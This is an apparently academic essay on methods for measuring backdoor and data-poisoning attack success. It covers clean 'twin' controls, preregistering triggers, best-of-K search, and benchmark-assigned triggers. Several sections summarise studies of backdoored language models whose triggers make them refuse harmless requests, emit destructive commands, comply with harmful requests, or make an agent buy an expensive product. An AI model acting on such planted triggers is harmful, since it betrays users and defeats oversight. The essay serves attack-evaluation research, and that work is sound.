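Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, give a good definition of a clean model trained "in the same way" as the victim. Their "never-poisoned twin" comes from an identical training run, with the same recipe, schedule and seed, except that the unmodified original replaces each poisoned example. They use twins to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy, but the same models would work here. Even a few poisoned images can spoil a twin. The benchmark software they used does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins they trained with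 it contained up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000. For an attack that blends a pattern into the whole picture, ten images were enough to give the twin an ASR of 11–16%, compared with 2–3% for models that had never seen the pattern. They accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%.

This control takes little extra work for a trigger fixed in advance. One unpoisoned model can serve as the control for any number of triggers, since none of them is in its training data. Many experimenters already train such a model to compare accuracy, as Khan and Abusaqer did for every dataset and classifier.

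A pattern found by searching the finished victim needs a stronger control than testing that same pattern on a clean twin. An adversarial perturbation computed for one network may fail on another, even one trained on the same clean data. The pattern could therefore score high on the victim and low on the twin even if the poison had no effect, and subtracting the twin's score would wrongly attribute the difference to the backdoor. The fair comparison repeats the whole search on the twin with the same budget, much as Sun and colleagues did by applying their method to clean classifiers.

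Triggers prepared on a surrogate model also need the control test on an unpoisoned victim, even when the attacker fixes them before the victim is trained. *Silent Killer* (2023) describes attacks that compute a universal adversarial perturbation on a surrogate and use it as the trigger. Such a perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many different inputs, so it may also fool an unpoisoned victim to some extent.

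The control can also make a low success rate more informative. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained language models on data with and without poison. In one test of a four-billion-parameter model, the trigger produced the attacker's output 16.2% of the time after a first round of fine-tuning. That would be a poor score for an image attack, but the unpoisoned models scored 0.0% on every test at every size and stage, so essentially all of the 16.2% is due to the poison. The study had only one unpoisoned run per size, so it can't show how much this baseline varies, although an output that specific is unlikely to appear by chance.

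### The protocol step by step

A full version of fixing in advance has six steps.

1. **Explore on development victims.** The experimenter trains and tests as many models as the budget allows, tries out triggers, corrects mistakes and logs every run. None of these models supplies a reported figure. This gives a promising trigger a chance to emerge without contaminating the result. Nobody outside the group can check that the log is complete.

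2. **Write down the plan.** For an image trigger this means its pattern, size, opacity and position, along with the target class and the poisoning rate. If the claim is about a family of triggers, the record also needs the rule for sampling its members. It states the number of training runs, the scoring formula and the conditions for excluding a run. A detailed record stops the experimenter from adjusting any of these after seeing a score, but whatever it omits remains adjustable.

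3. **Timestamp the plan.** The experimenter deposits it with a public registry or publishes its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash lets the triggers stay secret until publication. It proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the experimenter had yet to train the victims.

4. **Train fresh victims and unpoisoned models.** The victims' scores played no part in the choice, so on average they show no selection inflation. If they all share one architecture and dataset, the result may not hold for others.

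5. **Test every recorded trigger.** This prevents the experimenter from quietly abandoning a trigger that starts badly. It does not prevent selective emphasis. A group that records ten triggers and puts the best one in the abstract has brought the inflation back, so the plan should name the main result, such as one particular trigger or the average of all ten.

6. **Report everything, including failures.** Readers can then compare the results with the plan. They still can't see studies that the group never published.

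Some seemingly minor entries in the plan matter. Abad and colleagues' 2023 paper on trigger characteristics in image classification treats size, position, colour and poisoning rate as the most relevant parameters, so a record that only reads "a white square" leaves most of the choice open. The target class may matter less. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports that changing it for four attacks on CIFAR-10 moved the ASR by less than one percentage point. It is still worth recording, because doing so takes almost no effort and other attacks may be more sensitive to it.

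Experimenters can also choose how to calculate the ASR. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates it separately for each original class and then averages these rates. The result can differ from the ASR for all images pooled together, but only if the classes have unequal numbers of test images. An experimenter who chooses between the two formulas after seeing the results has another chance to pick the higher figure.

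The plan has to include the number of runs because an experimenter could otherwise stop when the average looks good. The number of runs also determines the precision of the result. With the run-specific spread of 8 points assumed earlier, the average of five fresh victims has a standard error of 8/√5, or about 3.6 points. With twenty victims, the standard error is 1.8 points.

Exclusion rules can bias results the most. Suppose, as before, that a training run learns the backdoor completely 60% of the time and otherwise not at all. An experimenter who drops the failures as faulty runs will report an ASR of 100% instead of 60%. Excluding runs with a low ASR can be sensible when the question is different. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues required an ASR of at least 90% before applying a defence for some of their measurements, because removing a backdoor that the model never learned wouldn't show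 that the defence works. A measurement of attack success, however, should count the failed runs. A safe exclusion rule depends on something other than the ASR, such as a crashed run or a clean accuracy so low that any user would reject the model.

No written plan can prevent unreported exploration, and its effect depends on which victims are used. If a group secretly tries 200 triggers on development victims and then honestly tests the best one on fresh victims, the reported ASR is still an unbiased estimate for that trigger. The only problem is that readers will underestimate the effort behind it, which matters when they compare it with a method that had one try. If the group secretly trains the supposedly fresh victims before registering the plan, the ASR is as inflated as it would be without a plan. It is also inflated if the group deposits twenty sealed plans and later opens only the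 one that worked.

A public registry that lists every deposit makes the last trick harder. The plan could also commit the group to take its training seeds from a public random number released after the timestamp, so that nobody could have trained those exact victims beforehand. The group could still have trained similar models early, so having an outside party train the victims would protect better against this.

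### Preregistration in practice

Other sciences call this preregistration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces it to clinical trials and describes how researchers register their hypotheses, design and analysis on a public platform that adds a timestamp, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. Machine-learning researchers have experimented with it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2020 and 2021.

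*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) acknowledges that people disagree about whether preregistration suits research on computational methods. Much of this research consists of trying things until one works, so a plan written at the start would soon be obsolete. The paper suggests that researchers could run preliminary experiments first, or register the method of selection instead of the final settings. Both approaches work well for choosing triggers. A plan could state that the experimenter will try 20 triggers on development victims, then test the one with the highest average on fresh victims.

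A more serious difficulty is that preregistration relies on the data not existing yet, whereas anyone can rerun a finished model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this for studies that use a language model to label data, where a researcher can adjust the prompt until they get the result they want. Under its protocol, the researcher registers the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

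They tested the idea on two tasks in which the effect was absent by construction. One asked models to pick out AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. When a combination of prompt and settings produced a false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. They then preregistered their own experiment, and six of seven such combinations failed on the new model. These figures concern prompts, not triggers, but they show how often a false result tuned to one model disappears on the next. About a quarter still survived in the two tasks. In backdoor research, a pattern that fools clean models could likewise work on newly trained victims, and the test on an unpoisoned model is meant to detect this.

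Anyone can verify that Thomas and colleagues made their plan before the next language model appeared, because an outside company decides when that happens. Backdoor researchers usually train their own victim models, so readers have to trust that they fixed the triggers before training.

Backdoor papers rarely state the full rule explicitly. In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues recommend several runs per experiment, averages with standard deviations, equal tuning effort and a test of each defence with no attack present. These recommendations overlap with the protocol but do not specify when the trigger must be chosen. No major backdoor benchmark appears to require a dated record of that choice.

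Recent papers on related questions have registered parts of their experiments in advance. Xu, Xu and Zhu recorded some of their comparisons in a dated file before running them, and later reported which predictions had failed. They hosted the file themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an entry in a public registry, which they would not control. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) went further. It froze its hypotheses on 4 October 2026, before the first attack run, and published hashes of the plan and of the files the plan named. It added every later change as a dated amendment and left the original text alone. One amendment redefined a simple comparison attack six days later, and the paper discloses that this attack was never run. The study poisoned the documents that a language model looks up, not its training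 data, but the same record-keeping would work for triggers.

Many experimenters get part of this protection by using conventional triggers. One of the four attacks in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* used the same white corner square and target class as Khan and Abusaqer, so readers have little reason to suspect that either group picked the square because it scored well. Convention cannot provide this assurance for a new attack whose trigger has not been used before.

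### Two objections

A trigger fixed in advance may be a poor one, in which case the evaluation will underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. In security, underestimating an attack is more dangerous than overestimating it. The protocol partly addresses this problem because it sets a deadline for choosing the trigger but doesn't limit the work that goes into the choice. The *Narcissus* attack, which computes its trigger entirely on a surrogate model, far outperformed an attack with an arbitrary trigger. If an experimenter records a poor trigger after a careless search, the results show only what a careless attacker could do, and the log of development runs should show how careful the search was.

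The objection is partly right. Sun and colleagues found a patch that reached 89.2%, almost 17 points higher than the planted trigger, and the poisoning caused its effect. Testing only the planted trigger will underestimate the worst that could happen to a particular finished model. Testing a fixed trigger measures what a data poisoner achieved with the trigger they committed to, but it doesn't put an upper limit on what someone with access to the finished model could do.

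The other objection, which is correct, is that a result for one fixed trigger is weak evidence about others. More training runs won't help, because they average out random variation between runs but not the effect of the trigger itself. In the worked example that effect had a standard deviation of 6 points, so a precise result for one trigger could easily be 6 points above or below the method's average. The mismatch results of Li and colleagues are another reason for caution, since even a changed version of the planted trigger can fail on the same model.

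A single trigger can't show how well a whole class of triggers works, whether it is chosen before or after training, and choosing it after training also biases the reported success rate upwards. It is better to fix a sample of triggers in advance. If the claim is about white squares in general, the plan can define the permitted sizes, positions and opacities, draw a random sample of squares before any training, and commit the experimenter to reporting all of them. Combining those results into one score is a separate problem. If the plan names only one square, the paper should claim success only for that square.

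## The case for reporting the strongest attack a search can find

Testing a trigger fixed in advance gives an unbiased result for an attacker who would have used that trigger. But someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy has to consider real attackers, who can try several triggers and keep the best. An average over arbitrary triggers includes failures that such an attacker would have discarded.

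Suppose that 19 of 20 candidate triggers succeed on 10% of inputs and the twentieth succeeds on 95%. The average is about 14%. A defender who reads that figure may conclude that the attack barely works, even though an attacker who finds the twentieth trigger will nearly always succeed. An experimenter who picks one trigger at random in advance will miss the strongest one 19 times out of 20, no matter how many victim models they train. On this view, experimenters should search for the strongest attack they can find and report it along with the size of the search.

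Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, also start from the principle that security guarantees concern the worst case. They studied poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image. They ran 900 such attacks on photographs of planes, with eight trials each. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. They treat the image that is hardest to poison as the worst case, which the average hides, because they want to know whether the attacks are as effective as people think. For a defender worried about backdoors, the worst case is instead the choices that work best for the attacker, and an average hides those as well.

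### A search with the trigger held fixed

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from *Pick Your Poison*, in which Muhamed and colleagues searched over which training examples to poison. They kept the trigger fixed, so their results bear on trigger choice only by analogy. Picking one set of examples after testing many raises the same statistical problem as picking a trigger that way. But changing the trigger also changes the test inputs, so a search over triggers can find a pattern that fools unpoisoned models as well. A search over examples cannot exploit that weakness, because the choice of examples doesn't affect how an unpoisoned model responds to the fixed trigger. Muhamed and colleagues expect the best examples to depend on the trigger and leave a joint search to later work. More direct evidence comes from *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), where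 the values chosen for a trigger strongly affected the ASR even when the trigger used the same features.

In their main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, in three settings. In the first, a date phrase before the prompt makes the model refuse a harmless request. In the second, the same phrase makes it output a destructive system command. In the third, a passphrase makes it agree to a harmful request. The attacker poisons two to five examples from a pool of 800 or 900, and the experimenter mixes them with 100 or 200 clean ones. A larger version of each setting uses more examples and longer training.

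Experimenters usually pick the examples to poison at random, or at least without optimising the choice. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) notes the same of attacks on models that process code. Muhamed and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects the success rate. Within each of the three settings, they varied only which examples they poisoned, and success rates across the settings ranged from 3% to 80%. The table gives their results for the smaller version, where a run means one complete fine-tuning and test.

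| How the examples were chosen | Runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| At random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Strongest rival method | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Strongest rival method | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS (their own method) | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

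The refusal setting supports the argument best. In that setting, 82% of the random sets had an ASR of zero, so an evaluator who drew one set at random would usually conclude that the attack does not work. A search with the same number of poisoned examples reached an ASR of 72%.

SAILS makes better use of its runs than random search because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. It trains a small text model on the sets already tested, uses this model to rank a very large number of untested sets, and then tests only the most promising. Because the ranking can be wrong, SAILS always makes its final choice from the sets it has tested in real runs.

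### What separate test prompts remove

Muhamed and colleagues chose the best random set in the table by its loss on 100 validation prompts (150 in the compliance setting), then measured its ASR on separate test prompts. Its reported ASR is therefore not simply the highest of 1,500 test scores. They used the loss, which measures how improbable the attacker's output is under the model, because it can rank two sets that both have an ASR of zero.

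Testing the selected set on new prompts removes luck with the validation prompts. If two sets are equally strong but one happens to suit the validation prompts, that one is selected, and its advantage then disappears on the test prompts. In the notation used earlier, the new prompts provide a new draw of E, the test-sampling error.

Both groups of prompts share the same draw of R, the run-specific effect, because the same fine-tuned model answers them. If that model's training run went unusually well, both scores are high.

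Muhamed and colleagues made their runs reproducible by using full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, so a given set of poisoned examples produces the same result each time. This makes methods easier to compare, but it doesn't average over chance effects in training. The poisoned set that performs best in 1,500 such runs may owe part of its lead to a good fit with this exact training procedure and these clean examples, and repeating the run would reproduce that advantage.

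The reported scores are probably also a little high because the table shows the strongest SAILS configuration in each setting. When Muhamed and colleagues compared two search strategies, using either one throughout gave an average of about 72 or 73%, not 77%. Those averages are still far above 56%.

The other concerns Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters that they fine-tuned through an online service. They reported an ASR of 72%, the best test score among ten final picks, so in this experiment they did use the test prompts to make the selection. Scores on the service varied by about 7 points either way between seeds. If the ten picks were equally good and 7 points were the standard deviation, the best would score about 11 points above their average by chance. That is too small to explain the whole lead over the best of 200 random sets, which reached 46%, but a fresh run of the winner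 would give a better estimate than 72%.

### What equal budgets changed

According to the paper's abstract, SAILS leads the strongest rival methods by 30 points. Those methods estimate each example's influence separately and add up the estimates. They had 10 runs in each setting to test their top-ranked sets, while SAILS had 1,500.

Muhamed and colleagues then gave 1,500 runs to the rival with the best average. Its score rose from 40% to 56%, which cut SAILS's lead from 37 points to 21. So 16 points of the original lead came from the number of runs. The remaining 21 are better evidence that SAILS is the better method. With 1,500 runs, the rival did no better than 1,500 random sets, which also reached an average of 56%.

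Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain this kind of error with a medical example. Comparing the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year survival rate on the old one is meaningless, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because it would only make both rates more precise. Their paper is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the point applies to any comparison between the best of 1,500 attempts and the best of 10.

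Giving each search the same number of runs can still be unfair if some runs take longer. In the larger version of the three settings, one run took about 40 minutes, compared with 3 in the smaller version. SAILS learned from about 1,500 short runs, then used about 10 long ones, and averaged 69%. Random search averaged 34% with 10 long runs and 52% with 120, which took about as much computing time as all of SAILS's runs combined. Matching the computing time therefore cut SAILS's lead from 35 points to 17.

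The size of the budget can also change which method looks best. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model on which a run takes about a minute. An influence method reached 36% with only 10 runs, which is competitive for such a small search. Random search levelled off at about 45%. SAILS reached 68%, and a method that trained another language model to write the poisoned examples reached 74% after about 6,500 runs. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many runs SAILS needed, about 370 in the main text and about 1,068 in an appendix. These are about an eighteenth and a sixth of the runs used by the 74% method.

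The strongest attack a search finds shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, even if the success rate has stopped rising. An evaluator who had tried only random search would have seen the success rate level off at 45% and might have called that the worst case, but better searches found much stronger attacks with the same trigger and the same number of poisoned examples.

The low cost of searching supports reporting the strongest attack found. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that 1,500 runs in one of the smaller settings take 76 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or roughly $75 to $150 at cloud prices. An evaluation that assumes nobody would spend this much is hard to defend. The estimate covers only one use of the finished method. The reported experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 processor-hours, and unreported exploration roughly doubled that. The 76-hour estimate is the right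 one for a later attacker, who can use the published method without developing it, but the development total is more relevant to a reader who wants to know how much trial and error went into the method before it beat its rivals.

### Whether the advantage lasts

An attacker often does not know which model someone will train on the poisoned data. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tested whether sets that are good for one model remain good for others. They took ten sets that SAILS had selected on Llama-3-8B and ten random sets, and tested all of them on nine other models without further search. For each model, they compared the best selected set with the best random set, using the loss instead of the ASR.

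The selected sets won on six of the nine models in the refusal setting, four in the command setting and six in the compliance setting. That is 16 wins out of 27. Two equally good methods would be expected to win 13 or 14 each. Some wins were negligible, such as a loss of 0.590 against 0.591 on Gemma-2-9B. In the refusal setting, almost all the average advantage came from Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model used for the search. In the command setting, one random set had a loss of 0.006 on Mistral-7B, while the best selected set had 0.438.

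This comparison also favors the attacker, who would have to test ten sets on each new model to know which was best. Muhamed and colleagues also compared each set's average over all nine models. By that measure, the best selected set beat the best random one in all three settings, though only narrowly for the command. Overall, the selected examples carry over to other models to some extent, but without the large advantage they had on the original model.

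The result may differ for image classifiers. With 20 poisoned images out of 50,000, the selection method in *Diversity Matters* reached an ASR of about 90 to 99% on four network architectures and beat random choice on all four.

Muhamed and colleagues also retrained Llama-3-8B in the ordinary way, updating it on random batches of 32 examples. They used five seeds for each winning set and did not repeat the search, so the sets were tested on models the search had not used. SAILS's sets still had a higher average ASR than the best influence method's in all three settings, although results varied considerably between seeds. The test did not include random sets, so it does not show whether SAILS would also have kept its lead over the best of 1,500 random sets.

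Doubling the clean data gave the most telling result. With full-batch training, the ASR fell to 0% for both methods, but with random batches and the same training data, SAILS's sets reached as much as 71% for individual seeds. An evaluator relying on the reproducible full-batch result would have wrongly declared the attack defeated. Reporting only the 71% would have overstated the attack's strength, because that figure comes from the luckiest of several runs.

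These tests don't undermine the main argument for searching, which is that some choices are far more effective than average and an attacker with a modest budget can find them. But which choice is strongest depends on the model and the training procedure, so the 77% in the table applies to an attacker who can test choices on a system nearly identical to the victim's.

### An attacker who can query the finished model

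An attacker with access to the deployed model can make choices after training, such as which of several planted triggers to use, as in *Red Alarm*. This attacker cares only about that model, so an experimenter can simulate them by searching on the same victim model whose results are reported, as long as the paper limits its claim to that model and states how many queries the search took.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, studied an attack in which this later choice is essential. Their trigger is an ordinary word, "dormant", in the model's own previous answer. The attacker first asks a harmless question that should lead the model to use the word, and then makes a harmful request. Either step can fail, so they measured how often the first question produced the word and how often the model complied with the harmful request once the word had appeared. They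 called only the second rate an ASR. The success rate of the whole attack is the product of the two rates.

On a broad benchmark of 200 first questions, the word appeared between 22% and 65% of the time, depending on the model and the poisoning rate. Once it appeared, the model complied 84% to 100% of the time. For one version of Gemma-7B, the whole attack therefore succeeded about 22% of the time (22% × 100%), even though the reported ASR was 100%.

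Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for using questions that often failed to produce the word. They also wanted to check that the model still refused harmful requests when the word had not appeared, which they couldn't do with questions that always produced it. To see what an attacker could achieve, they picked five questions by hand from the test pool and asked each one 40 times. The word appeared every time, for all four models and all three poisoning rates.

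They argue that this curation fits the threat because an attacker needs only a few questions that work and can prepare them, whereas a benchmark has to cover a broad range. For the rest of the paper, they therefore treat the ASR as the success rate of the whole attack.

The argument is sound for this attacker, who writes the first question and can test it in advance. The 100% success rate is also unlikely to be an accident of selection. If the 40 answers were independent, a question that really worked 65% of the time would have about a three in 100 million chance of succeeding 40 times in a row. The repetitions would add little evidence if the model gave nearly the same answer each time, but the same five questions also worked on all twelve fine-tuned models.

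The evidence for the whole attack is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the five curated questions produced the word. They did not report what happened when a harmful request followed, so their figure for the whole attack combines a first step measured on those questions with a second step measured on the broad benchmark. The word may work equally well after a curated question, but running the full conversation would have shown whether it does. The broad result still matters because it shows how much the attack depends on the attacker's preparation.

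Repeated attempts raise the success rate in a similar way. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. An average ASR of 5% does not guarantee this, because if 5% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, repeating them changes nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that when they increased the randomness of a model's answers, the average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. A paper that reports success after repeated attempts should therefore measure it directly and state the number of attempts, K.

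The same work compares two ways of choosing the attacker's best answer from K answers. In the first, a separate scorer chooses an answer and a judge decides whether it is a success. In the second, the judge does both, so one mistaken approval is enough to record a success, and the chance of a false success grows with K. The second method is analogous to choosing and scoring a trigger on the same test inputs.

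A copy of the model helps the attacker even more. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who keeps a local copy and optimises inputs on it, a threat that the overall ASR can miss.

### Conditions for an honest best-of-K figure

A best-of-K figure is useful to a defender if an attacker could carry out a similar search, which depends first on what information the attacker has. *Pick Your Poison* used the victim's clean training examples in each run, and someone who contributes a few documents to a public dataset would not normally have those. If the paper's attacker is that contributor, the search should be run on surrogate models trained on other data.

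The budget has to be public and the same for every method in a comparison. It should count abandoned triggers as well as those the paper mentions, along with changes to the training settings and repeated runs. If some runs need more computation than others, it should also give the computing time. Where possible, a curve of the success rate against the number of runs is better than a single point, because defenders differ in how much effort they expect from an attacker.

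Evaluations should report the average alongside the maximum, because neither alone shows how easily an attacker could find a strong attack. Muhamed and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a language model that buys products on a website. They poisoned its training data so that it would buy one expensive pair of sneakers whenever a user asked for sneakers. Among 750 random pairs of poisoned examples, the average ASR was 8.5%, the median was 0% and the maximum was 84%. An attacker who tried one pair at random would usually fail. But about one pair in twenty exceeded 66%, so a persistent attacker would need only a few dozen attempts to have a good chance of finding one.

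Finally, researchers who make a claim about models that other people have yet to train need to confirm it on new victim models. If they claim that the trigger works across models, some of the new models should have architectures that the search did not use.

In the earlier example of ten triggers, the main result would then be the winning trigger's 65.5% on fresh victims, reported next to the 60% average. Its 75.4% from the search would appear only in the search record.

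## The case for triggers drawn at random or set by a benchmark

Whether a trigger is fixed in advance or found by searching for the strongest one, the people who invented the attack usually choose it. Readers have to trust that those people wrote their plan before training in the first case, or counted every run in the second. The third view is that the trigger should instead be drawn at random, set by a shared standard or chosen by an outside organisation.

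In the strongest version of a random draw, an attack's inventors first hand over finished code. An organiser then draws 20 triggers from a published distribution, trains a new victim model for each one and reports all 20 results. The inventors may have run a thousand private experiments, but they couldn't have used them to pick the triggers, because the organiser hadn't drawn any yet. Those experiments could only improve the method, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Trigger selection therefore adds nothing to the expected result, even if the inventors are dishonest.

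In the earlier worked example, single results varied around a mean of 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average result over 20 random triggers, each tested on its own victim, would have a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. Comparisons between methods can be more precise if every method gets the same 20 triggers. If a trigger is equally easy for two methods, its effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The standard error of the difference then falls from about 3.2 points to 2.5.

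Someone other than a method's inventors has to choose the seed for the draw, after the code is final. A seed is a number that determines all of a computer's random choices, and organisers often use one so that others can reproduce the draw. But anyone who knows the seed also knows the draw and can adapt a method to it. Inventors who choose their own seed can also try thirty and publish the best result, which is post hoc selection even though the triggers look random.

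### The same images and limits for every attack

Schwarzschild and colleagues took an early step in this direction with a benchmark released in 2020 and published in 2021. They had found that papers tested attacks under very different conditions, often with few trials and hand-picked classes. One attack, which needs no trigger, had mostly been tested by poisoning pictures of frogs so that the victim model would misclassify a picture of a plane. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the attack on that pair of classes, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 92% on randomly drawn pairs. The hand-picked classes made this attack look weaker, so a fixed choice doesn't always make an attack look stronger, but it still makes the result hard to compare with others.

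Their benchmark removes several choices. The organisers use a seeded random assignment to pick which images the attacker may poison and which test images the attack must get misclassified, and they use the same assignment for every method. No colour value in a poisoned image may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. They also fix the dataset, the number of poisoned images, the network designs and the training settings. For most tests, they average results over 100 trials. In the version that trains networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may poison 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the score is the average over three network designs.

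Fixing the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset separately matters. Most papers describe the attacker's budget only as a percentage. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, the success rate of one backdoor attack rose from about 6% to 92%. An author who chose the dataset's size could have made this attack look strong or weak.

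However, the benchmark does not choose the trigger. Backdoor attacks may use any patch of 5 × 5 pixels, so their inventors can still try many patches and submit the best. With 100 trials per patch and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The best of ten equally good patches would then exceed the true rate by about 8 points on average by chance, if their results were independent. At a true rate of 3%, the excess would be between two and three points.

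That is more than the gap between the two backdoor attacks in the benchmark. Both leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged. The clean-label attack alters images of the target class and adds a faint patch. The hidden-trigger attack adds no visible patch, but alters images so that the network represents them as if they contained one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated each attack's original conditions, they measured success rates of 86% for the clean-label attack and 69% for the hidden-trigger attack. In the from-scratch benchmark on CIFAR-10, the rates were 1.0% and 2.7%. The 2.7% figure appears to be a mistake, since the separate results for the three networks (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.7%, but either way the attack almost always failed.

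The choice of trigger can't explain this fall by itself, because many other conditions changed too. The hidden-trigger attack, for example, originally poisoned 800 images and retrained only the last layer of a network. In the benchmark, it had 500 images and the whole network learned from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one condition at a time, with these results:

| Change to the original conditions | Clean-label attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
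|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Normalised images, random flips and crops, a common training algorithm | 1% | 11% |
| Colour values changed by at most 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| The other attack's patch, resized | 2% | 51% |
| From-scratch benchmark, all conditions together | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Ordinary training practices alone cut the clean-label attack's success rate to 1%. The benchmark's patch size helped this attack, whose original patch was 3 × 3, but hurt the hidden-trigger attack, whose original patch was 8 × 8. Because several of these changes can each make an attack fail almost completely, the total drop can't be divided among them.

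In the most relevant result, replacing only the picture in the patch cut the clean-label attack's success rate from 86% to 2%. The effect on the other attack is less certain, because the paper lists a drop of 8 points, which fits an original rate of 59% but not the 69% it reports elsewhere. The benchmark leaves the choice of picture to the attack's inventors, so it can equalise almost everything else and still let them make a choice that determines whether the attack succeeds.

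### When the trigger is part of the method

Assigning the trigger pattern as well works for an attack like BadNets, which can use any simple pattern. But some methods consist largely of a way to compute a good trigger, and giving them a random patch would remove their main contribution.

Pang and colleagues had to deal with both kinds when they built TrojanZoo, their platform of eight attacks and fourteen defences. They built it partly because earlier papers had tested two well-known attacks with triggers of different shapes, sizes and transparencies, on different datasets and networks, which made the published scores difficult to compare directly.

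Their description of an attack separates the choice of which triggers are permitted, limited by shape, transparency or pattern, from the choice of the one trigger the attack uses. Some of the eight attacks take a preset trigger. Another fixes the shape and position and computes only the pattern, and the most flexible one adjusts the trigger and the network together. A benchmark can set the limits for all eight, but it can choose the specific trigger only for attacks that don't depend on computing one.

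If a benchmark's organisers only set limits on triggers, an attack that computes its trigger is compared with BadNets using a stock pattern. The first attack may do better because of its trigger search rather than because it plants triggers better. This advantage can be large, since Pang and colleagues report that adjusting triggers and networks together greatly improves attacks. Organisers can separate the two effects by testing each method twice, once with assigned triggers and once with triggers the method computes within common limits. In the second test, BadNets should also get a trigger search with the same budget. A method that wins only that test has a better trigger search.

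A shared platform can also standardise how much clean accuracy an attack may lose. During training, an attacker can often accept a larger loss in exchange for a higher ASR. In the formula that Pang and colleagues use, the network minimises its errors on triggered inputs plus λ times its errors on clean ones, so a smaller λ gives the backdoor more weight. They object that most papers report only one ASR and one drop in clean accuracy, which doesn't show how well the attack can trade one for the other. Suppose one attack reaches an ASR of 95% and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, while another reaches 90% and lowers it by half a point. We can't tell which is stronger until both are tested under the same limit, such as a loss of at most one point. A shared limit stops authors from picking whichever balance suits their attack, but it does not restrict the trigger.

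BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, applies a standard pipeline on a much larger scale, with 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences in its 2024 version. Common code removes many differences in how researchers implement and train each attack. But the number of pairings is a poor measure of the variety of triggers. If an attack always uses one default trigger, testing it against hundreds of defences, networks and poisoning rates still tests only one trigger. In the earlier model, all these pairings share the same L, the trigger's lasting effect, so averaging over them does not reduce it.

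An organiser who takes each attack's default trigger from its original paper treats the attacks equally from then on, but inherits any search already done for a good trigger. The copied trigger may be the best of thirty for one attack and the first one tried for another. Retraining on new victim models would remove the part of the advantage that came from luck in those searches, but the attack with the more thorough search would keep its better trigger.

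### Triggers hidden from the people under test

A disadvantage of publishing a standard is that everyone can prepare for it. The largest attempt to avoid this was TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran tests from 2020 and published its final report as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Its organisers trained 19,264 models, planted backdoors in about half of them, and asked research teams to write programs that could identify those models. TrojAI tested defences, so it restricted the choices of people who invent detectors, but the same procedure could restrict people who invent attacks.

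In each detection round, the organisers released some models for practice and kept the test models on machines at NIST. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran without an internet connection. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to the teams instead, but that would have let researchers inspect them by hand and could have revealed information about the triggers.

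In the early rounds, the organisers drew triggers at random within limits they had chosen. The images showed invented traffic signs on real road backgrounds. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, which describes the first round, each trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides and a random colour, stuck onto the sign. To learn whether size affects detection, the organisers aimed for polygons that covered about 6% or about 20% of the sign, varying randomly by up to 4 percentage points either way. They also set the share of poisoned images in the target class at around 10% or 50%.

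NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes a second round that drew triggers from a wider range. A trigger could be a polygon or one of five photo filters that alter the whole image. Polygons covered 2 to 25% of the image, and the share of poisoned images ranged from 1 to 50%. The hidden test models came from the same distribution as the practice models, so teams knew what kinds of triggers to expect but not the specific ones.

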